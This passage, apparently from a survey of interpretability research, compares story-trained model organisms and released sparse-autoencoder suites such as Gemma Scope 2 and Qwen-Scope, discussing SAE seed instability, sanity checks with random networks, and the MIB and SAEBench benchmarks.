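Other researchers have used story models to test interpretability tools. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built one where researchers know what an SAE should find, which they don't know for GPT-2 small. Each of its five layers has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any token. The MLP block's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, much like the sums that SAEs and transcoders are designed to find.

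The neurons were fairly easy to interpret. GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to guess which new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% by chance. Circuits were also small. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. It kept 95% of that probability when all but 11 neurons were set to zero, and 20% when only those 11 were removed, so other neurons could partly replace them. On 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to keep 95% of the probability, and the median was 12.

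Korznikov and colleagues then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer and scored each with

score = average over true directions of (cosine similarity to the closest learned direction)

The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. This is useful evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the parts that produced them. The comparison favoured the transcoder, though, because a transcoder has almost the same mathematical form as this model's MLP block. Ordinary models don't have such a block, so the gap might be smaller in them.

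*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) traces connections between SAE latents in a six-layer story model. The model's MLP blocks multiply pairs of inputs, which lets researchers read from the weights how two latents interact. In one circuit, latents for negative words such as "bad" had almost no effect alone but a strong effect together with latents for "not" or "never". The researchers say they cherry-picked this example.

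### Taking all the weights apart

The closest attempts at a complete account have used models trained on general text. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the layers of a small transformer into pieces that each respond to one direction in the network's activity and write to one other direction. The decomposition allowed for 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 ended up in use.

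That model has four layers, a width of 768 and 67 million parameters, which almost exactly matches the 33-million TinyStories model when its embeddings are counted. But it was trained on the Pile, the general text collection used for Pythia. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies another decomposition method to GPT-2 small and to models with about 2 and 8 billion parameters.

Dan Braun had co-written the paper on SimpleStories, a successor to TinyStories, so he knew that story datasets were available. A small network was evidently still useful for decomposing weights, but it did not need to be trained on simple stories.

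### Once upon a time, 59% of the time

The main complaint about TinyStories is repetition. Finke and colleagues found "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories. They also found duplicates, garbled characters and graphic violence, and objected that the stories had no labels for topic or style. According to notes from the SimpleStories project, the stories are also too short.

These flaws affect what researchers find inside the models. Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on each dataset and listed the strongest links from one token to the next. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link ran from the start of a story to "once". Garbled characters accounted for roughly 6 to 10% of the strongest links. In the SimpleStories model, most of the strongest links joined parts of a single word, such as "anx" and "iety".

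SimpleStories has about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt sets a theme, topic, style and narrative feature, and often the first letter of the story. Some themes, such as betrayal, cooperation and scheming, are meant for research on AI alignment. These settings are only rough labels for the stories, since GPT-4o-mini could recover a story's topic 49% of the time but its style only 14.5%. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of the English stories.

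The SimpleStories models have 1.25 to 35 million parameters, including embeddings. A GPT-based judge rated the largest above the 33-million-parameter TinyStories model, but the difference may not be due entirely to the stories. SimpleStories uses a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens instead of GPT-2's 50,257, and that change alone raised coherence by 26.7 points out of 100. Finke and colleagues did not train a TinyStories model with a similarly small vocabulary, which would have separated the effect of the stories from that of the vocabulary.

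There is also some doubt about whether childlike language makes the stories easy to learn. *Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) trained small models on two matched datasets, one with a child's vocabulary and one with words from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The models learned to write about equally coherent text from either, and became coherent sooner with the harder words. Machine-written stories may not be very childlike, either. *On the Automatic Generation and Simplification of Children's Stories* (2023) examined 750 stories from several language models, and every one contained words too advanced for a six-year-old.

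The number of different short word sequences in a dataset did predict success, with fewer being better. All the repetitive datasets in this comparison were machine-written and all the varied ones came from the web, so some other property of machine-written text could be responsible. But if Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick are right, the repetition that Finke and colleagues criticise is part of why TinyStories works, and a more varied successor loses some of that advantage.

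Researchers were still using the older dataset, TinyStories, in 2026. Korznikov and colleagues used it, as did Im and colleagues and *Prototype Language Models*, which calls it a microscope. Korznikov and colleagues took their sentence about hungry Jack from Eldan and Li's paper and compared their model's loss with that of the original models, which they could not have done with SimpleStories. They also released 35 new story models, with checkpoints.

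### From stories to general text

A mechanism found in a TinyStories model may be missing from a general language model, or work differently there. Two of these studies checked their results on broader text.

Im and colleagues then tested their formulas on Pythia-1.4B, recalculating them from 100,000 samples of web text. The model has MLP blocks, so they couldn't compare weights directly and instead compared which tokens the model treated as related. Early in training, the formulas matched the model closely in every layer, except for attention in the first. The match weakened as training went on, starting with the earlier layers. Their account of how learning begins therefore carried over to a larger and more complicated model, but the particular associations didn't have to, because the researchers calculated new ones for the new text.

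When Nguyen repeated his analysis on Wikipedia, the best rule based on simple statistics matched the model's top choice 68% of the time, down from 79% on TinyStories.

Both checks concern broad statistical patterns. Neither tested whether a circuit or set of SAE latents from a story model also appears in a general one, so they can't show whether the 11 neurons behind "eat" have a counterpart in Pythia. Pavlick made the same point to Quanta using the example of mice, which may be good models of human vision but poor models of human depression.

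## Released sets of sparse autoencoders

Each sparse autoencoder (SAE) fits a single model, because its dictionary describes the activity at one place in one network. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B both represent each token with 4,096 numbers, so an SAE trained on the first could run on activity from the second and return a list of active latents. The list would almost certainly be meaningless, because the two models learned their directions in separate training runs.

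Good SAEs are expensive to train, so researchers have a reason to study a model that already has a released set. Epstein and Edgar's mutants similarly gave phage researchers a reason to study T4, because they were a great help in that work but couldn't be used to study T1.

### From twelve SAEs to four hundred

In February 2024 Joseph Bloom released 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small, one per layer. Their input is the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer adds to. According to their download page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, each has about 25,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens of web text.

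Within a day, outside readers found that a misplaced function in Bloom's code kept "ghost gradients" from working as intended. This technique revives dead latents, which are never active and so waste space in the dictionary. Bloom ran further tests and reported, in an update to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, that the SAEs were still quite good, and they remain available.

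Other groups then made their own SAEs for the same model. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists four more sets from 2024, including one from OpenAI.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. In *Gemma Scope*, they gave as their reason that most academic groups could not train SAEs on larger models. They covered every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters and three layers of the version with 27 billion. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and 30 million latents, or over 2,000 SAEs counting the versions with different levels of sparsity. Training took over 20% of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of model activity to disk because rerunning the models for every new SAE would have cost more.

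These SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU. If z is the signal reaching latent i, then

fᵢ = z if z > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Training sets a separate threshold θᵢ for each latent and directly penalises the number of active latents. Because this count has no usable gradient, training uses an approximate one.

Llama Scope, also from 2024, did the same job for one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

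### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released a much larger suite for Gemma 3 on December 19, 2025. Gemma 3 comes in five sizes (270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters), each with a base and a chat version, which makes ten models. The table summarises the suite's contents as *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes them. Width is the number of latents in a dictionary.

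| Instrument | What it rebuilds | Where | Widths, in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | residual stream, attention output or MLP output | every layer of all ten models | 16 and 262 |
| SAE, wider choice | the same three sites | four layers of each model | 16, 65 and 262, plus about 1,000 for the residual stream |
| Transcoder | the MLP block's output, from its input | every layer of all ten models | 16 and 262, plus 65 at four layers |
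| Crosscoder | the residual stream at four layers together | all ten models | 65 to about 1,000 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the MLP outputs of all layers together | the 270-million and 1-billion models | 262 and 524 |

Every layer has 12 SAEs, because there are three sites, two widths and two levels of sparsity. It also has eight transcoders, since each combination of width and sparsity comes with and without a skip connection. The skip connection is an extra term in the transcoder's output:

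ŷ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ + Sx

Here x is the MLP block's input and S is a table of numbers learned during training. The term Sx accounts for the part of the block's computation that is a simple linear transformation, so the latents can describe the rest. McDougall and colleagues found that adding this term improved the copy.

A model may build up one concept over several layers. Separate SAEs for each layer would then each capture a piece of the concept, or capture the same thing repeatedly. Tools that span several layers address this problem.

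The team made the SAEs for the chat models by training the base models' SAEs further on conversations. Earlier DeepMind work had found that most latents carry over from a base model to its chat version. This transfer is a partial exception to the rule that an SAE fits only one model, and it lets users compare a latent before and after chat training.

According to Google DeepMind's announcement, the *Gemma Scope 2* project (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope. Its tools have over 1 trillion parameters in total, about 37 times as many as the largest model they are used to study.

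### When "lion" absorbs the letter L

The new suite also uses a training method meant to reduce a flaw called feature absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) repeats an example from earlier work, in which one latent is active on words that start with L and another on the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the sparsity penalty discourages this.

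Write g for the direction that means "starts with L" and s for everything else about "lion". The SAE can rebuild the activity in two ways:

x̂ = g + s, with two active latents

x̂ = (g + s), with one latent whose direction already combines them

The copies are identical, but the second uses fewer active latents, so training favours it. The first latent now means "starts with L, unless the word is lion". Someone who reads the passages where it is most active will see only words starting with L and will probably miss the exception. A latent for email scams could similarly miss those about Nigerian princes if a narrower latent had absorbed them.

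Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls, makes absorption more costly. It chooses several dictionary sizes m and adds up the reconstruction errors:

loss = sum over m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + sparsity penalty

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. The smallest group has to make the best copy it can alone, so it tends to fill up with general latents. If "starts with L" is in that group and "lion" isn't, the general latent can't stay off on "lion" without spoiling the small group's copy.

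In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team says only that this kind of training has been found to help reduce absorption. The company's announcement makes the stronger claim that the training "resolves certain flaws" of the first suite, but the team's wording seems safer. McDougall and colleagues still list as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs fix a related problem, feature splitting, in which one latent in a small dictionary splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

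### Qwen and the suites of 2026

Alibaba released its own suite in May 2026. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, six of them base models. Multiplying out the layers and versions gives 544 SAEs. A month later, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added SAEs for three Qwen3 chat models, on the grounds that these are closer to what people use. The table draws on that paper's comparison of the main suites.

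| Suite | Released | Models | Sites | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's SAEs | February 2024 | GPT-2 small | residual stream | public |
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2, three sizes | three sites, some transcoders | Google's own |
| Llama Scope | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | three sites, transcoders | public |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, ten models | three sites, transcoders, several layers at once | Google's own, plus chats |
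| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, seven models | residual stream | Alibaba's own |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | June 2026 | Qwen3 chat models, three sizes | three sites | public |

The last column matters to anyone who wants to check a suite by retraining it. Outsiders can retrain Bloom's SAEs, but for Qwen-Scope and the base-model SAEs in Gemma Scope they don't have the original training text and can only train on similar text.

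Individuals also release suites. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model, but each SAE was trained only on programming text (110 million tokens), so the suite may be a poor guide to how the model handles other kinds of text, such as poetry.

Some researchers also publish transcoders on their own. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses sets from four sources, covering Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. It concludes that many transcoder latents are "neurons in disguise", which would mean that the transcoder only rediscovered parts the model already had.

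### Looking up latent 6791

Neuronpedia is a website with a page for each latent in many of these suites. A latent's address gives the model, the SAE and a number. For example, one page is for latent 6791 of the SAE "2-res-jb" in GPT-2 small. The 2 is the layer, and "res-jb" stands for "residuals by Joseph Bloom".

The page has two machine-written descriptions of the latent. GPT-3.5's is "words related to organisms", and GPT-4o-mini's is references to living organisms and their relationships within ecosystems. The latent is active on 0.018% of tokens, or about one in 5,600. When active, it raises the scores of next tokens such as "organisms", "spores" and "bacteria". The page also gives the path to the SAE file.

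A second group can use that path to load the same SAE with SAE Lens, a free library that Bloom maintains with David Chanin. They can then run new text through GPT-2 small and read f₆₇₉₁(x) at every token. A passage about a single microbe in a dish, with no mention of an ecosystem, would be a useful test because the two descriptions lead to different predictions for it. Because of absorption, the latent may stay off for some organisms, so the group should look for those cases as well as the passages where it is most active.

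To find out whether the latent's direction affects the model's output, they can change the activity h and let the model continue:

h′ = h + αd₆₇₉₁

A positive α strengthens the direction and a negative one suppresses it. In an example of suppression from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen model had slipped into Chinese while answering a question in English. The Qwen team found a highly active latent for Chinese text, number 6159, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. Repeating this also requires knowing which SAE the latent belongs to, because all 544 SAEs have a latent 6159.

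Phage researchers also relied on exact labels, but their labels told them what traits to expect. A laboratory that ordered T2r knew what its plaques should look like, so it could notice if it received the wrong stock. A latent's number is arbitrary, and the same number at the wrong layer or width gives an unrelated latent without any warning. Such mistakes are easy to make. In Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the download page for the 4-billion-parameter chat model has sample code that requests layer 12 from a folder that should contain only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Layer 12 is one of the four layers for the 270-million-parameter model, so somebody probably copied the example from there.

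Users also need to prepare the model's activity as it was prepared for training the SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested 44 released SAEs from four suites. The Gemma and Llama SAEs leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, while OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 require the user to rescale the activity first. Qwen-Scope's developers discarded activity with extremely large values, which is common at the first token of a text, but didn't specify the cutoff, so outside groups can't be sure they are testing those SAEs on the kind of activity they were made for.

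(Not everyone needs to run the model. Neuronpedia lets visitors try their own text on some suites, though its *Qwen Scope* page only lets them browse.)

### Same data, different seed

Everyone who loads 2-res-jb, one of Bloom's sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, gets the same latent 6791. It is harder to tell whether that latent reflects something about GPT-2 small or an accident of Bloom's training run.

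Paulo and Belrose of EleutherAI tested this on Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the model's sixth MLP block. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and only the random starting weights differed.

Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to decide which ones to compare. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the copy. For each kind of direction, they used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of the two dictionaries' latents with the highest total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

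Only 42% of the latents were shared. Across nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, with 131,000 latents each, shared only 30%.

Many of the unshared latents looked interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when a language model used it to identify passages on which the latent was active. The algorithm paired this latent with one in the other SAE, but their similarity was only 0.10.

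The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries. SAEs with the standard ReLU function and penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest entries. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides a useful division of a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

According to DeepMind, every SAE in the first Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Anyone who matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 may therefore have found agreement that came partly from the shared initialisation.

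The most detailed reply is from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated

p = (number of other SAEs with a similar latent) / 95

where "similar" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. The average was about 0.75. Some 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they came back in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning that they came back in at most 5%. This looks better than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the test is easier because it ignores the encoder, and the model and dictionary size were different too.

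Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random groups of stable latents and of unstable ones, making the unstable groups four times as large because unstable latents are active less often. Deleting the stable latents still did far more damage to the autoencoder's reconstruction of GPT-2's activations and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

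Taken together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activity in every run, so they were not just noise. For example, if the model uses a flat plane within its space of activity, one SAE may describe the plane with a latent pointing north and another pointing east, while a second SAE uses north-east and north-west. No single latent matches, but both pairs describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data whose true directions they knew. They note that this shows how instability can arise but doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises that way.

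Some SAEs are more stable but less accurate. An SAE with the standard ReLU and penalty had only 0.3% unstable latents, but its reconstruction captured 83% of the variation in GPT-2's activity, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity. With more training, the unstable share of TopK latents fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, where it remained even after 10 billion tokens.

The usual quality scores are a poor guide to whether two SAEs have learned the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents closely matched latents in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

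A released latent that strongly affects a model's predictions has a good chance of appearing in another run, but a user with only one run can't tell which latents would recur. Gemma Scope 2 partly fixes this by including SAEs trained with extra random seeds, for one combination of width and sparsity, at the four layers with a wider choice of SAEs. A group that finds an interesting latent in one of these SAEs can look for it in the other seeds before building on it.

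### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

A second criticism concerns the descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In one version, they used the checkpoint EleutherAI saved before training began. In others, they replaced a trained model's weights, including or excluding its embeddings, with random numbers of the same average and spread. As a control, they gave a trained model new random numbers in place of every token, so a repeated word got different numbers each time.

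A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then described 100 latents from each SAE. To score a description, the researchers gave it to the Llama model with passages in which some words were marked, and the model judged whether the marks showed where the latent was active.

The control scored close to chance. The random networks did far better, and in Pythia-6.9B their scores overlapped with those of the trained model. The gap between random and trained networks was wider in the smallest models.

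A random network still turns the same word into similar activity each time, so an SAE can find a latent for a word such as "Tuesday", and a description of that latent will be accurate. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens each latent responds to. This number rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if the later latents were more abstract, but stayed low in random networks. They accept that some latents in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but they object that the usual scores can't be used to identify which ones, and they recommend a random network as a routine comparison.

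Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. One version had random decoder directions that training couldn't change, and another had a random encoder. A third could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. On Gemma 2 2B, these partly random SAEs came close to normal ones. They scored 0.87 for descriptions, against 0.90 for normal SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts in single latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. However, a similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so the third version still had plenty of room to learn something.

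Their other experiment is harder to dismiss. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on it. All four captured about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all common. Those three included JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, whose methods Gemma Scope 2 combines. Real activity may be structured differently, but the result agrees with the earlier test on Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina's story model.

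Comparing autoencoders trained from different seeds can catch a failure that descriptions of latents miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though descriptions could still score well. The extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 are therefore more useful than their place in a table footnote suggests.

### Why DeepMind released the suite anyway

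The team behind Gemma Scope 2 had given basic research on SAEs a lower priority before the release came out. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in a post in March 2025. They had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts whose jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) were of kinds not found in the training examples. They had hoped that a detector built on a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

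The competitor was a linear probe, about the simplest detector there is:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A probe works directly on the model's activity x, and its weights are fitted to labelled examples. The probes performed almost perfectly, beat the SAEs, and took little compute.

The DeepMind team also cited parallel work by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), a group that includes two of the team's members. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAEs on several related tasks, such as spotting poor-quality data, and found that simple methods did about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers describe how promising results kept disappearing once they looked for a strong method to compare against, and admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

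McDougall and colleagues released the suite mostly because of other people's research. They point to a surge of work that uses SAEs to study models' behaviour and trace circuits, and say that the research done with the first Gemma Scope encouraged them. They remain interested in practical uses such as debugging strange behaviour, but are "less excited" about inventing new kinds of SAE.

The two decisions are compatible. A probe needs labelled examples, so its user must already know what to look for, while an SAE gives a list of candidate features to someone who doesn't. The negative results mostly concern cases where the user already knows, and Kantamneni and colleagues say they can't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks. That is a reason to keep SAEs available, but it isn't yet evidence that they are the best tool for exploring.

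Gemma Scope 2 will probably influence what newcomers study. The team's post recommends particular widths and sparsity levels to most users. It also says that ARENA, a training course in AI safety research, will replace the first Gemma Scope with the second in its teaching material, so its students will learn to use SAEs on Gemma 3.

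## What a shared specimen makes comparable

Anyone who downloads GPT-2 small, a Pythia checkpoint or a Gemma Scope SAE can work on exactly the object that another group studied. To see how this helps two groups compare results, it is useful to write a measured result as a sum of four parts:

R(m, s) = M(m) + S(s) + I(m, s) + noise

Here m is the method and s is the specimen. M(m) is how well the method generally does across specimens, and S(s) is how high methods generally score on this specimen. I(m, s) is the interaction, the effect specific to using this method on this specimen. Noise is the variation that would appear if the same group repeated the measurement, for example with a new sample of prompts.

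In this invented example, two methods for finding circuits, A and B, get scores out of 100 on two models. Method A contributes 50 points and B contributes 54, while model 1 adds 20 points and model 2 adds 10. The interaction between method and model adds or subtracts 4 points.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 50 + 20 − 4 = 66 | 50 + 10 + 4 = 64 |
| Method B | 54 + 20 + 4 = 78 | 54 + 10 − 4 = 60 |

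One group tests method A on model 1 and reports a score of 66. Another tests method B on model 2 and reports 60. Method A appears to be 6 points better because the first group happened to use the easier model, but B is better on average. Readers can't tell this from the two reports, because the groups used different methods and different models.

If both groups use model 1, its 20 points are in both results and cancel:

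R(B, 1) − R(A, 1) = [M(B) − M(A)] + [I(B, 1) − I(A, 1)] = 4 + 8 = 12

B now leads by 12 points, which is correct for model 1. But only 4 of those points reflect a general advantage, and groups that have only model 1 can't distinguish them from the 8 that are specific to that model. On model 2 the difference is 4 − 8 = −4, so A leads by 4 points. Sharing one specimen removes the specimen effect but not the interaction. To estimate the interaction, the groups need several shared specimens, which is a reason to use a panel of seven phages rather than one.

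Some differences between results are too small to distinguish from noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) estimates the noise by repeating a measurement five times. Given that estimate, two single results must differ by about 3.93 standard deviations to be distinguishable with 95% confidence. If the standard deviation in the invented example were 2 points, the threshold would be 7.9 points. B's lead of 12 would exceed it, but A's lead of 4 on model 2 would not.

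### Disagreements about the same weights

Because the weights of GPT-2 small are shared, researchers can retest the same heads that the original IOI study examined. In *MURANO* (2026), Makou, Böge and colleagues repeated parts of that study with new software. The three name movers again did the most to support the right name, and the two negative name movers did the most to oppose it.

The results for the S-inhibition heads were less consistent. Patching the route from these heads to the name movers should reduce the right name's lead. It did for name movers 9.9 and 10.0, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the normal and altered sentences, but for 9.6 the lead grew by 4.9%. Knocking out all three name movers barely changed the lead, which went from 3.484 to 3.520, whereas Wang and colleagues had found a 5% fall.

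If the two groups had used different models, these differences would mean very little. Because the weights were identical, the cause has to be the prompts, the replacement activity or the code, and a third group could change these one at a time to find it.

These other choices can matter a great deal. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual IOI sentences, with no approximation, and found that a connection's importance varied widely from one sentence to the next. They then drew 100 new samples from the same set of examples, searched for a circuit in each, and compared the results using

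J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit)

Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have a Jaccard index of 50/150, or one third. In the task of completing a range of dates, changing several settings at once produced many different circuits, and no setting reliably made them more alike. Méloux and colleagues conclude that researchers should report a circuit with a measure of its stability, as they would for any other statistical estimate. A published circuit reflects the prompts and search procedure used to find it as well as GPT-2 small itself.

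### A treaty and a set of habits

A small group negotiated the phage standard, whereas GPT-2 small became a standard through convenience and habit.

Biologists have adopted some shared organisms for convenience and chosen others deliberately. Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, note that researchers often took up mice, rats and frogs because they already had them. The zebrafish's promoters chose it deliberately around 1990, after watching how others had organised research on a nematode worm and on thale cress, a small weed. Pythia resembles the zebrafish, because its developers listed what a research model should have and then trained one. GPT-2 small is more like the rat, because researchers took it up when it was already available.

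Thale cress researchers chose their plant deliberately, but they called the choice "fortunate" because several of the plant's advantages emerged only later. Strain B was probably a lucky choice in the same way.

When researchers adopt the same model for convenience, they standardise whatever comes with the download, usually the weights and perhaps the training data. Prompts and scoring rules aren't included, so somebody has to propose them and persuade others to adopt them.

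| Standard | Specimen | Host or inputs | Conditions or scoring | Shared techniques or software | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage treaty | seven phages, as stocks that can drift | *E. coli* strain B | standard growth conditions | plaque counting, taught at Cold Spring Harbor | questions and methods |
| GPT-2 small | one file of weights | no agreed prompts, though many groups reuse the IOI templates | no agreed rule | TransformerLens, by habit | prompts, scoring and replacement activity |
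| Pythia | weights and checkpoints | training text in a known order | no agreed rule | a tool that reconstructs the training text | tasks, prompts and scoring |
| TinyStories | weights | training stories | no agreed rule for interpretability | none in particular | tasks, scoring and often the model, since many groups train their own |
| Released SAEs | weights of a model and a dictionary | no agreed prompts | preparation of the activity, sometimes incompletely described | SAE Lens and Neuronpedia | how to judge a latent |

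The phage researchers had a less exact specimen than anyone who downloads GPT-2 small, but they agreed on more of the experiment around it.

### Fixing the prompts and the scoring

Two benchmarks from 2025 try to supply the missing parts. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues compare methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and on a fifth model that they trained to have a known IOI circuit. The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions.

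Every sentence comes with a fixed altered version for patching, so two groups can't get different results by choosing different replacements. Final scores come from a private test set, which for IOI uses names and objects that don't appear in the public sets. All groups also use the same scoring rules, which give GPT-2 small an accuracy of 92% on the public IOI test, whereas figures in earlier papers ranged from 13% to 99.6%.

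For circuits, the basic measure is

f = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

where m is the gap between the scores of the two competing answers, and "nothing" means the model with every component patched. A circuit with f = 1 matches the full model. A circuit can exceed 1 if it leaves out components that oppose the right answer, as the negative name movers do. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot it against size. One score is the area under this curve, which rewards a method for finding components that help. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which is lower when the circuits behave more like the model. Using many sizes means that a method can't win through a lucky choice of cutoff.

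On average, the best method estimated the effect of each connection from gradients taken at several points between the normal and altered inputs. A second set of tests measured how well different methods could locate a known variable, such as the correct answer to a science question, within a model's activity. A supervised method, trained with labelled examples, did best. SAE latents from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope were generally no better than the raw numbers in the activity. For example, in locating the answer to the easier science questions in Gemma 2, the average scores were 88% for the supervised method, 82% for the raw numbers and 70% for the SAE latents.

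The benchmark also contains a real example of the reversal in the invented table. Patching connections one at a time to measure their exact effects is much slower than estimating those effects. The table gives the second of the two circuit scores on IOI, and a lower score is better.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimate from gradients at several points, averaged over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 |
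| Random choice of connections | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching is slightly ahead on GPT-2 small and far behind on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow, and that measuring connections one at a time may miss how they interact. A later method that traces whole paths through the network showed the same pattern, scoring 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen, where lower scores are better. If its developers had tested it only on GPT-2 small, it would have looked like one of the best methods available.

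GPT-2 small is usable for only one of the benchmark's four tasks. It got 6% of the multiple-choice questions and none of the addition problems right, so there was no successful behaviour to explain on those tasks.

### Ranking sparse autoencoders

The other benchmark, *SAEBench* (2025), does a similar job for SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Pythia-160M. They scored each SAE on eight metrics, including how well it copies the model's activity, how well a language model can describe its latents, and how much absorption it shows. They did not combine the scores into one number because users want different things from an SAE.

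Karvonen and colleagues' main result is that Matryoshka SAEs, at the usual levels of sparsity, came first on five of the eight metrics, although they reproduced the model's activity slightly less well than the best designs. One of the five, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession. The experimenter deletes the few latents most closely tied to gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at judging profession alone. Matryoshka SAEs had a clear advantage on this test in Gemma 2 2B but not in Pythia-160M. The researchers think the smaller model may represent such concepts too weakly for the test to work, so they based their main comparisons on Gemma. That is sensible, but it means that most of the published ranking comes from one model.

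Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, later measured the noise by running each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The most reliable metric uses 113 datasets to test whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept. Two single runs of it can be distinguished if their scores differ by at least 0.008. Another metric deletes the latents tied to one category and checks that classifiers for other categories still work. With 50 latents deleted, its average score was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083, so comparing two single runs would be almost useless.

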